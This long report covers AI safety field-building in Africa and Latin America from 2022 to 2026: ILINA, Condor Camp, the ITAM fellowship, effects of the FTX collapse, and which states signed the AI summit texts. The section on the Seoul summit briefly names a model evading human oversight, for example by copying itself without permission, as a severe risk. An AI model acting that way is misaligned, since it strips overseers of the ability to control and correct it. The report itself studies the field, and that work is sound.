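# AI safety field-building in Africa and Latin America

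## What AI safety field-building is, and what the two regions started with

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Field-building means finding and training people, setting up organisations and raising money for a new area of research or policy. Since about 2022, small groups in Africa and Latin America have been doing this in cities such as Nairobi, Cape Town and Buenos Aires, through courses, reading groups, weekend research events and mentored placements. Much of their method came from Britain and the United States, where the field grew around a few universities, charities and AI companies, but the two regions did not start with the same conditions.

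### The terms

AI safety has no universal definition, as Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) note in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. They use the term broadly, for preventing and reducing harm from AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses a still wider definition that includes ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms. The courses that bring people into the field have usually used a narrower one. According to its web page, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* dealt mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems and did not cover every AI risk or ethical concern. (Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.) Somebody in Lagos who signed up to learn about AI safety could easily have expected the course to cover more than it did.

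Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, including through humans losing control of it. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and disinformation. Facial recognition in Uganda is an example. Police there claim that the cameras helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. Segun and colleagues report that activists worry about a government with a poor human rights record having such a tool.

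Catastrophic risks and present harms differ more in timing and evidence than in kind. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, sorted risks into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society at large. Malfunction covers both biased outputs, which are common now, and loss of control, which remains a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, distinguishes risks with documented harms from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. How broadly to define safety, and which harms deserve attention first, became the main dispute around the groups in both regions.

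A general-purpose AI model can do a wide variety of tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves, for instance whether it will help a user plan a cyberattack. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. Segun and colleagues trace the institutes in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada to the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023. In 2025 they found no such institute in Africa.

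Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. Many of them came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest dangers facing humanity, and donors close to the movement paid for much of the early work on AI safety. They also contributed a good deal to the training route described next.

### The usual route into the work

Newcomers typically take an introductory course, join a reading group or research sprint, do a fellowship, write a first paper and finally get a job. Some skip steps or take them in another order, but organisers still plan around this sequence. They often call it a pipeline, and describe people dropping out as leaks.

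BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and, according to its *About us* page, has trained more than 10,000 people. Its courses are free and online. The technical safety course takes about 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two or three hours before each two-hour video discussion with around eight others and a facilitator. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, staff scout for promising participants during the course, introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship leads, and run a small-grants scheme.

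*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024), BlueDot's own review of one round of its course, reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a final project. Judges rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, so 28% of participants produced a high-quality project. Earlier rounds did worse, with 36% submitting a project in March 2024. Jones thinks the improvement may have come from keeping people in the same discussion group throughout, with weekly goals and project templates. Participants also valued the group for holding them to their reading.

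It is harder to establish whether such a course changes careers. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 people who received places that year. It estimates that 18 of them were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said that they wanted such a career. BlueDot claims that the course sped up their move into the field, and believes that most of the other 20 would not be in it without the course. Those 20 are the more useful figure for judging whether the course changes careers, but the figure rests on application forms, a survey and BlueDot's own judgement, with no comparison group. At roughly £440 a student, the course cost at least £7,500 for each career that it redirected.

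The next step is cheaper and more local. A reading group needs a room, a list of papers and someone willing to turn up every week. A research sprint, or hackathon, gives small teams a few days to produce a short piece of research. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists a three-day online hackathon by Apart, a 30-hour project sprint by BlueDot and a seven-day in-person bootcamp by ML4Good. These activities let organisers see what people can do, which a CV from an unfamiliar university may not show. People lost at this stage mostly lack direction. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes people who become interested but never hear where to go next, and others who are put off by the community's technical vocabulary and social habits. It acknowledges that some of these explanations are speculation by people who have run or completed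 programmes.

A fellowship is a paid or mentored research placement of weeks or months, and it is where the route narrows sharply. MATS, a programme with sites in Berkeley and London, published its selection figures for summer 2026 in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
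| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Other programmes are no easier to get into: *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* gives a typical acceptance rate of around 3%. Part-time, unpaid online fellowships are less selective. The *Roadmap* estimates that somebody who applied to three to five projects at SPAR, one of these fellowships, in autumn 2025 had about a 20% chance of acceptance. Organisers want fellowships to produce finished research and people whom a laboratory or institute will hire, but most applicants are rejected, and many of them stop applying.

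Chance contacts help some of them continue. In a comment on the *Complete overview*, a mid-career grantmaker describes being turned down for a job at a large funder, which sent thoughtful feedback but no pointers to courses or advice. A college classmate who worked at the funder had already given him or her both, and kept in touch. The commenter thinks the attempt would very likely have ended with the rejection if not for the classmate.

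A fellow's first paper gives the fellow a credential and gives the organiser evidence to show funders. Many fellows start with a paper for a workshop, a smaller event that is attached to a major conference and has a lower bar for acceptance. Some projects are abandoned at this stage, when the placement ends and the mentor moves on to the next cohort. Fellows often do not get a job afterwards. The *Complete overview* describes "fellowship hopping", in which people go from one placement to another. It says most of them are applying for jobs the whole time, but the jobs are hard to get.

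### Starting from Nairobi or Buenos Aires

Distance matters little at the start of this route and more at each later step. A reading group works as well in Nairobi as in London, and anyone with a good internet connection and good English can take the online course, though Jones reports complaints that its discussions of AI governance were rather centred on the United States.

According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the MATS fellowship takes all nationalities, pays a $15,000 stipend and covers housing and travel. These are generous terms, and about half the fellows are international, though that includes people from rich countries such as Canada. The scoring of applications is a harder barrier. For its largest track, MATS gives research skills half the weight in a combined score, then multiplies that half by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.6 depending on how closely the applicant's experience matches the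 projects they applied for. Two applicants with perfect marks would end up at 1.00 and 0.80 if one had worked on a closely related problem and the other on a distant one. Mentors have good reason to want relevant experience, but it is much harder to get for a student in a city where nobody supervises AI safety research, and the scoring does not adjust for this.

AI safety field-building in both regions has faced four shortages. No company in Africa or Latin America builds frontier models, so local researchers study the leading systems from outside and don't meet laboratory staff at reading groups. There are few senior researchers in the subject, and a promising student usually has to find a mentor by video call. Local funders have put little money into the subject, so it relies on foreign philanthropy, much of it close to effective altruism. Most of the jobs are abroad. BlueDot names Anthropic,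 Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among the employers of its alumni, and it moved its own headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and keeps most of its staff there and in London. Governments have not made up for these shortages. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

This makes success hard to define. An organiser in Buenos Aires who places a graduate at a London institute strengthens the field but loses one of the few people able to teach the next group, whereas the same placement by an organiser in London also strengthens the local community. The Buenos Aires placement is still a good trade for anyone who thinks the world needs more safety researchers, wherever they live. Wiaterek and colleagues instead want what they call capacity: skilled researchers, evidence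 on the local effects of AI, and the means to test models, all under the region's own control. By that standard, a programme that only sends people abroad has not yet succeeded. Local groups have had to serve both aims, often with the same small grant.

### The communities that were there first

Both regions had machine-learning communities before the AI safety groups formed. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African machine-learning researchers, first met in Johannesburg in 2017. Masakhane, a volunteer network formed soon afterwards, builds translation and other language tools for African languages, most of which commercial systems served badly or not at all. Khipu, a Latin American meeting with a similar purpose to the Indaba's, first met in Montevideo in 2019. Like the safety groups after them, all three had to train researchers and keep them in touch with one another far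 from the rich laboratories.

Both regions already had organisations and researchers working on technology policy. Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, had studied access to digital technology and its regulation for years before anyone there ran a course on catastrophic risk. In Latin America, digital-rights organisations and university researchers were working on state surveillance and automated decisions in public services.

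These communities were concerned with bias, data, labour and rights. They asked why systems performed worse on African faces and languages, who owned the text and recordings used in training, how companies treated the workers who labelled data and moderated content, and how police might use face-recognition cameras. Wiaterek and colleagues judge that African leaders, too, have given more attention to bias than to other AI risks. They regard this as a gap, since they also fear manipulation, worse armed conflicts and, at the extreme, human extinction.

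A new safety group therefore had to recruit from the same students and seek an audience at the same conferences, where many people regarded AI safety as someone else's concern. The gap had narrowed somewhat by 2025. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has 25 authors, including a researcher from Research ICT Africa as well as Wiaterek and Abungu, who had argued that year for a permanent African task force on AI safety and security.

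### Chronology, 2022 to late 2026

- 2022–2023: The first programmes open in the two regions, among them ILINA in Nairobi and Condor Camp, a Brazilian initiative. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a leading donor to effective altruist causes, goes bankrupt.
- 2023: Organising begins in Cape Town. In November Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
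- 2024: South Korea hosts the next summit in May. Over this year and the two that follow, Buenos Aires becomes the centre of a Latin American network.
- 2025: France holds its summit in February. In April the first Global AI Summit on Africa, in Kigali, endorses an Africa AI Council, which the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa had initiated.
- February 2026: The new International AI Safety Report appears on the 3rd. The India AI Impact Summit follows in New Delhi from the 16th to the 20th; BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's briefing on the report, presents it as the first opportunity for the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) to lead on AI governance.
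- 2026: AI Safety South Africa runs a research fellowship in Cape Town with the University of Cape Town and two foreign partners, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* recounts. The United Nations takes up AI governance in a dialogue of its own, and national legislatures debate AI bills.
- Autumn 2026: MATS adds a third yearly cohort and, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

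## The first programmes and the loss of funding, 2022–2023

The organisers who opened the first programmes in Nairobi and Brazil in 2022 had come to AI safety largely through longtermism, a view common among effective altruists that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They count advanced AI among these risks, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so students in the programmes often learned about all three together.

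### Starting in Nairobi and Brazil

ILINA looks for talented people across Africa and trains them to work on large problems that few others work on. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, has law degrees from Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and from Harvard. According to his profile at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he was also lecturing at Strathmore and studying for a PhD at Cambridge.

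ILINA first ran its programme, a seminar for undergraduates and a fellowship for recent graduates, in 2022. In 2024, the seminar lasted 12 weeks from mid-June, and students could attend in Nairobi or join online from anywhere in Africa. Fellows also attended the seminar, then spent at least 20 hours a week on their own research projects from early September to late November. Each fellow had a mentor and received $3,500. They could work on AI governance, technical alignment, animal welfare, or pandemics and other biological risks.

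ILINA combined an introductory course, a reading group and a fellowship into one programme, which was open only to Africans and lasted less than six months. Newcomers elsewhere usually have to find these separately. A graduate in Kampala could start with no contacts in the field and finish with a mentor and a piece of research.

ILINA's early money probably came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder close to effective altruism that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It recommended $294,000 to Abungu to organise a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for advanced and recent undergraduates from across English-speaking Africa. The grant description does not name ILINA, but the connection is a fairly safe inference because the organiser and participants match and ILINA is the only fellowship that Abungu's biographies list him as running. The grant's wording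 suggests it dates from 2022 or 2023, since by early 2024 ILINA was describing its subject as animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, with no mention of longtermism. The sum would have paid for 84 stipends at the 2024 rate, so it presumably also covered staff and more than one round.

Condor Camp began as a search for talent among Brazilian university students. Renan Araújo, one of its founders, is a lawyer who had worked on criminal justice reform and led a nonprofit that advised people in prison. The camp took students away for about a week of talks, workshops and career advice, with existential risk as the theme.

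Araújo found longtermism awkward to present in Brazil. It is usually contrasted with "neartermist" causes such as poverty and disease, which are urgent in a poorer country. He thought many local organisers recoiled from talking about future generations. One solution was to describe how a rare disaster would harm things people already cared about, as COVID had harmed schools, hospitals and economic growth. Another was to include AI risk inconspicuously among causes of more obvious local importance, which he admits he did more than once.

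### How the FTX collapse reached them

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange, launched its Future Fund in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum, the fund made grants worth around $100 million before it shut in November, when the exchange collapsed. It recommended a $160,000 grant for Abungu to write and publish a book on longtermist currents in historical African thought. It also recommended two grants, together worth $1.18 million, for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with which Abungu was affiliated and where Araújo had worked.

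The fund had announced more than 100 grants by late July 2022, none of them to ILINA or Condor Camp. It may have funded them in its remaining three months, but this evidence suggests that the collapse did not directly take money from either programme. In mid-2023, Araújo described how the collapse could still hurt such projects. His account covers AI safety field-building in low- and middle-income countries that previously had practically no AI safety community, and divides the period into three phases.

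He calls the period up to November 2022 the growth phase. Experimental projects could get funding easily, which is how many projects in poorer countries started. Bright generalists from effective altruism could lead them without a deep understanding of AI safety. The stakes seemed low because most of these countries offered no clear path to working on advanced AI, and the whole field learned something from seeing how the projects turned out.

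The crisis phase lasted from November 2022 to March 2023. The Future Fund's money was gone, and for a while every other grantmaker became slower and more wary. Araújo guessed that experimental projects suffered most, which would include many in the two regions. AI safety's reputation also suffered, because people now associated it with a bankrupt crypto exchange and with separate scandals over racism and sexual harassment that involved prominent figures in effective altruism. By Araújo's account, professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers, some of whom had been to Condor Camp, that the work was unrigorous and resembled a doomsday cult.

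The harm also outlasted the shortage of money. Araújo observes that organisers in poorer countries more often help pay their families' bills, and that many young people there believe they will get only a few chances at a career. By the time a grant arrived months later, some had moved on or were unwilling to go through it again. This seems the most useful part of his account, because it explains how a brief funding gap can end a project for good. Someone in the same position in London could more easily wait for the next grant or find other work in the field.

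His evidence is his own work at Condor Camp and conversations with dozens of other organisers. He says many projects froze, slowed down or died, but he names none and gives no count. Condor Camp survived. According to Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp*, the funder recommended $301,197 for it in June 2023, seven months after the collapse. Open Philanthropy gave it a further $652,465 in January 2024, a date that comes from Longterm Wiki's *Condor Camp*, a third-party record. The two grants total about $954,000, more than three times the grant to Abungu.

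By then Araújo's third phase, the mainstream phase, had begun. He dates it from March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, brought AI risk to a wide public already impressed by ChatGPT. Even the idea that AI might threaten human survival reached the national news in Brazil. Organisers no longer needed to introduce people to AI risk through other effective altruist causes, and some whose programmes had covered several risks, including Condor Camp, focused more on AI. Open Philanthropy was making grants again, though money was scarcer than in the growth phase and funders asked more of applicants.

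### Araújo's warnings

Wider interest made Araújo more careful. During the crisis he had written one memo on the difficulty of building longtermism in Brazil and another arguing that AI safety field-building should slow down worldwide. In the mainstream phase he still wanted a high bar for new projects, but now because many interest groups were competing for the attention of officials and professors. If the first AI safety group to reach a ministry was amateurish, the ministry could turn to somebody else and perhaps soon commit itself to a poor policy. He calls this poisoning the well. In most African or Latin American capitals, a group that makes a bad impression may be the only one an official ever meets, whereas London has dozens.

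He also worried that field-building might speed up AI development. Governments in poorer countries often feel that rich ones expect them to carry an unfair share of global burdens. He noted that Brazilian presidents of both left and right had treated environmental protection as a luxury for developed countries. Such governments may take a talk about AI safety as advice to catch up on AI. Organisers can use the wish to catch up to get safety measures adopted, but he thought even this framing might feed the race between powers such as the United States and China.

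The same could happen with individuals. Araújo had recently met people who were persuaded by safety arguments to leave a poorer country for a fellowship abroad, and who ended up doing capabilities research (work to make AI systems more powerful) at the leading laboratories. He concedes that the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear. Others had never cared about safety and were just drawn to AI. At one effective altruism conference, he had at least three conversations with people who wanted to build "AI apps".

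He also doubted how much difference a programme makes to its best students, who would probably find international opportunities without it. An organiser may therefore take credit for a student who went on to a famous laboratory but needed the least help. More newcomers could also produce more weak research, making good work harder to find.

Araújo advised would-be organisers to begin by training a small group of colleagues, without much publicity, and to ask experienced people for criticism early. They should approach senior officials only after building a record and winning those people's approval. He thought it was usually a mistake for new groups to go straight to lobbying or to writing policy research for their region. He added that asking for early criticism can feel riskier where it is not customary, and that newcomers tend to overestimate the danger.

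Araújo was less sure of this advice than of his history. He wrote that he might be wrong because public interest in AI could fade and a slow start would waste it, or because the first group to arrive sets the terms of the debate. He also wrote that field-building might do more for AI capabilities than for safety, in which case it ought to stop, and that his generalisations might apply only to Brazil. When a reader suggested that organisers no longer needed to worry much about advancing capabilities, since that was happening anyway, Araújo agreed that the concern had shrunk but thought organisers could still do damage in other ways.

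The advice is sensible about embarrassment but less sensible about who should be the judge. The experienced people whose approval he recommends were mostly in Britain and the United States, and they knew a lot about AI but little about how a Kenyan ministry works. A group that waits for their approval may also end up studying whatever those people find interesting. ILINA more or less followed his advice, starting with undergraduates and taking up African policy in earnest only later. But Condor Camp, which also began with students, closed.

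### Condor Camp's results

Condor Camp's third camp took place in Mexico City from 10 to 15 February, almost certainly in 2024. It covered AI safety, with advanced classes on governance and alignment, career panels, workshops and individual sessions with visiting experts. Participants also drew up projects to finish at home. Students from the applied mathematics school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank, took seven of the 17 places for Brazilians, according to FGV's *Condor Camp*. All seven held scholarships from an FGV centre that supports mathematics and science. Two students from earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator.

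Those seven illustrate Araújo's doubt about making a difference. They were already on scholarships at a leading institution, and some would surely have gone on to good research careers anyway. It is less clear whether they would have gone into AI safety, and Condor Camp tried to find out.

In 2024, while raising money for a camp in South Africa, Condor Camp reported that 32% of its alumni had shifted towards careers in AI safety, 25% were doing community building, 23% had done some research, and 4% held positions in the field. Its examples of positions were a research assistant at GovAI, a British think tank on AI governance, and a SPAR fellow. SPAR's placements are part-time and unpaid, so the 4% is a generous count. At the latest camp, 82% of participants thought it unlikely or very unlikely that they would have achieved similar outcomes without it. That is a high share, but they answered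 just after an expensive week that someone else had paid for. Condor Camp also surveyed the second cohort after 12 months and the third after six. Of the 70% who replied, 76% agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress in AI safety.

Two former participants wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of an AI model produce its behaviour, and started a class on it at FGV in Rio de Janeiro. Condor's organisation also helped students in Rio found impactRIO, an AI safety group, in July 2023. The group remained an unofficial club, and the university, which aims to become an AI hub for Latin America, eventually objected to it and withdrew its support.

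The South African camp, held in November 2024, is the best documented and the last on record. Condor Camp planned for 22 students and took 24. The camp ran for seven days, with lectures, exercises and career sessions, and had help from the AI safety group in Cape Town. It cost $61,004, or roughly $2,500 per participant, against a budget of about $70,000. More than half of the spending went on the venue and catering.

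Eight participants, a third of the total, later applied for entry-level openings, including a fellowship at Anthropic, and all eight passed the first screen. Condor reports that 8% advanced to later stages, which would be two people if that is a share of the whole camp. Six participants started university groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. Two participants (8%) took part in evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group. These numbers are small, but they count what participants did, so they are better evidence than the satisfaction scores, which averaged 4.71 out of 5.

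Condor Camp also asked participants before and after the camp what stood in their way. Mentions of lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8 and of uncertainty about career paths from 11 to 8, but mentions of worry about funding rose from 5 to 10. Several participants seem to have learned during the week how few paid openings there were, an awkward result for a programme meant to move people into them.

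The proposal had listed ways the camp might fail: participants might find the ideas too weird, they might become interested but do nothing, the camp might not suit South Africa, or it might make no difference to people who would have become involved in AI safety anyway. To reduce the last risk, Condor Camp promised to choose students who were new to AI safety. It also set aside $8,000 for projects after the camp, so that interested participants would be more likely to act. Condor Camp did not list these project grants in its account of spending, though it did not claim that every plan went ahead unchanged.

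Carolina, a member of the team, left to pursue other projects, and the South African partners took on more of the work of running the camp. Araújo had already become an adviser and was working as a research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. By 2026 Condor Camp had wound down. The reason is unclear, but the timing does not fit the FTX collapse, because the programme closed at least two years after the exchange did and after receiving the larger of its two known grants.

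### A fellowship in Mexico City

The AI Futures Fellowship dates entirely from the recovery. AmAristizabal and Fernandez (2023) presented it that July, in *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship*, as an eight-week programme for January and February 2024 at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City. It aimed to help people understand and reduce catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. By then organisers could state this aim directly, without approaching it through other causes.

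Each fellow agreed a project with a mentor at the start and would usually finish with a research report, on topics ranging from interpretability to the global race to build AI. The programme was for students and early-career people, mostly from late undergraduate to postdoctoral level, and did not require machine learning experience. Mentors gave about an hour a week, could do it remotely, and received $1,000 for the eight weeks. Remote, part-time mentoring was a sensible answer to the region's shortage of senior researchers, since a specialist in Oxford might have eight hours to spare but was unlikely to move to Mexico.

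The organisers also rented an office in the La Condesa district and offered spare desks to visiting AI researchers. They hoped fellows would learn from working beside them, as they might in Berkeley or London, but the visitors would leave when the programme ended. Applicants could come from any country, so the fellowship served as much to bring the international community to Mexico for two months as to train Mexicans.

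It had links with the older programmes. Abungu was an adviser, and at least one ILINA graduate became a fellow. Condor Camp's students were in Mexico City in the same season, and went on to a Latin American effective altruism conference. For a few weeks early in 2024, a good part of the small AI safety community in Africa and Latin America was in Mexico City or had a friend there.

The only round on record ran in January and February 2024, and the fellowship had closed by 2026. The announcement described a single round, so the organisers may never have intended a permanent institution. Unlike Condor Camp, the fellowship has no public figures on how many fellows took part or what became of them, so there is too little evidence to judge whether it succeeded.

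### ILINA from 2024 to 2026

ILINA kept running but changed what it taught. Its 2024 call still offered animal welfare and biological risks alongside AI. The research questions in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* are about AI governance, and are based on the premise that advanced AI is likely to transform the long-term future radically. They concern "highly capable AI", defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance in almost all cognitive tasks. They include how existing law could help prevent a catastrophe and how to stop advanced AI from leading to large-scale biological attacks. Two are about the Global South, which ILINA defines here as excluding China and the "Asian Tigers". These ask how to make its governments more concerned about existential risks, and what levers those governments and their people have to push AI development towards safety.

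The first question presupposes that governments should be more worried, and a critic could fairly object that researchers would be looking for ways to persuade people of a conclusion the programme has already reached. The second is more open, and arguably more useful to an African government, which may share the worry but see nothing it can do about it.

The fifth edition of ILINA's fellowship, in 2026, had two tracks. According to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing with AI-generated text on an effective altruism website, the governance track was for applicants with a background in social science or the humanities, and the technical track was for those with quantitative skills who could program in Python. Applicants needed an undergraduate degree by August. The programme was now remote, with occasional meetings in person. Weekly seminars ran from April to June, and the projects, which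 still took at least 20 hours a week, ran from August to November. The payment had risen to $5,000.

ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* sets out seven areas for governance projects. They are a good deal more practical than the questions of the year before:

- African AI policymaking: turning evidence, such as test results and data on the effects of AI in African countries, into recommendations that advance AI safety, with an eye to American policy and geopolitical limits.
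- EU law and the Global South: what countries that borrow from the EU's AI Act should change to suit their own capacity and safety goals, and how they can shape its influence on them.
- Whistleblowing: who should have legal protection for reporting a danger when experts disagree about whether it exists.
- Misuse evaluations: designing and running tests of how people could misuse AI for manipulation, surveillance and censorship, biological and chemical harm, or in fields such as healthcare.
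- Threat modelling: mapping the steps by which a harm could come about in a Global South country, for harms that would not happen without frontier AI.
- AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision: how the law of agency, contract and civil wrongs applies to them, and how it should change.
- Legal doctrine: how far existing law stretches to cover large-scale harm from AI, and who is liable when that harm was hard to foresee.

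The whistleblowing topic shows how specific the work has become. Whistleblower protection laws commonly require a "reasonable belief" in a material risk. Lawmakers wrote them with fraud and unsafe workplaces in mind, which an inspector can check. An engineer who reports that a model might one day help someone make a weapon is describing an event that has not happened and that other engineers think unlikely. ILINA asks fellows to find one unresolved question of this sort and to say whom their answer would protect, and when.

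The list also moves some way towards present harms by including surveillance, censorship, and data on what AI is already doing in African countries. The threat-modelling area is narrower and is meant particularly for harms that would not occur without frontier systems, so police facial recognition in Uganda, which does not need them, would probably not qualify.

Abungu's own interests moved in the same direction. His Cambridge profile lists traditional African thought on the long-term future among his subjects. His more recent profile at LawAI, a legal research institute, still describes him as ILINA's coordinator but lists liability for highly capable AI instead. Both profiles include algorithmic discrimination. He has also written about why the Global South should care about highly capable AI, and co-wrote a policy brief on the subject for governments.

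ILINA said in 2024 that some of its alumni had gone on to GovAI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. It did not say how many, so it is unclear whether these destinations were typical. Two of the three were outside Africa, and two were further fellowships, not jobs. ILINA's strongest claim to have built something in the region is that it still recruits there every year and that its fellows now work on African and Global South questions.

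### Why ILINA lasted

| | ILINA | Condor Camp | AI Futures Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nairobi | Brazil | Mexico City |
| Began | 2022 | 2022 | January 2024 |
| Format | Seminar, then a part-time project over about three or four months | Residential camp of about a week | Eight weeks in a shared office |
| Open to | African undergraduates and recent graduates | Brazilian students, and in 2024 a camp in South Africa | Students and early-career people from any country |
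| Payment | $3,500 in 2024, $5,000 in 2026 | Costs of the camp | Not stated; mentors received $1,000 |
| Latest known round | 2026 | November 2024 | January–February 2024 |

Early funding does not explain the difference. Condor Camp had far more known money than ILINA, and the AI Futures Fellowship started after the worst of the funding crisis. The two programmes running when FTX collapsed both continued, which suggests that the collapse was not decisive.

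Cost per person doesn't explain it either. A place at the South African camp cost about half of one ILINA stipend in 2026. But a seminar is easier to scale down than a camp. Camp organisers have to pay for a venue, flights and meals up front, and a camp cut in half is hardly worth holding. ILINA could hold its seminar by video, take fewer fellows when funding was short and drop subjects that no longer fitted. It moved online and changed its subjects between 2024 and 2026, but whether it ever had to cut the number of fellows is unknown.

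The most obvious difference between ILINA and Condor Camp is whether their organisers stayed. Abungu coordinated ILINA from its early years, still held the post in 2026, and had other employment and academic ties that did not depend on the programme. Condor Camp's co-founder moved into policy research abroad, and at least one other member of its team left in the year of the last camp. This fits Araújo's own observation that projects end when organisers cannot afford to wait for the next grant. But people may equally have left because the money or the purpose had already run out.

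Three programmes are too few to separate these explanations, and how long a programme lasted is a poor measure of its worth. Condor Camp published its alumni figures, its spending and a survey result that reflected badly on its prospects. ILINA has published detailed research questions but very little about what happened to the people who answered them. A funder could therefore make at least a rough estimate of how many careers Condor Camp changed per dollar, but could not do so for ILINA.

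## Governments at the AI safety summits, 2023–2025

Kenya and Brazil, where ILINA and Condor Camp had opened a year earlier, both took part in the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The two programmes were teaching students at the time, and there is no sign that either was involved in the summit. Over the next two years, eleven African and Latin American governments signed at least one summit text, Kenya joined a network of AI safety institutes, and the African Union published an AI strategy. People from the field-building groups began to write about these events in 2024, and by 2025 some were proposing new African institutions.

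### Who signed the summit texts

Each summit produced a joint text with a list of the states that agreed to it. The table below uses the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and the copy of the Paris statement posted online by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

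| State | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa | No | No | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uruguay | No | No | Yes |

The African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat, also signed in Paris. Three of Africa's 54 countries had signed at each of the earlier summits.

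The summit texts changed a good deal. At Bletchley, governments called bias, fairness and privacy critically important, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. But their agenda focused on frontier models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to make national policies that reflected it. A delegation from Nigeria or Chile could sign this without accepting that catastrophic risks mattered most.

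The ministers in Seoul described two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: helping people outside governments get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds above which the risk would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

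Much of the Seoul ministerial statement concerned companies outside Africa and Latin America. The ministers promised to promote outside testing of frontier models developed in their own countries, but no such models were being developed in Kenya or Chile. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments in Seoul, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* mentions the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe as places they came from. Two other passages of the statement mattered more to the African and Latin American signatories. Ministers accepted that they should have frameworks for managing risks from models used in their countries, even if developed elsewhere, and that test methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity.

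The Paris summit's statement had more signatories than those of the two earlier summits but covered safety the least. The hosts had replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name, and *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a move from managing risks towards adopting AI. The signatories' priorities were access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, competition, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. They praised the earlier summits and promised to keep working on risks to reliable information, but the statement omits the thresholds planned in Seoul. Britain and the United States did not sign.

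The two regions had the most signatories at the summit where signing committed them to the least on catastrophic risk. More African governments may have signed because the statement dealt with inequality between countries and acknowledged the African Union's strategy. More of them may also simply have attended, since France drew participants from over 100 countries. The lists of signatories alone don't show which explanation is right.

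### The smaller group

A smaller group of governments worked on safety testing. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed it with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. The same eleven parties agreed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). No African or Latin American government belonged to this group, though Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico signed the ministers' statement the next day.

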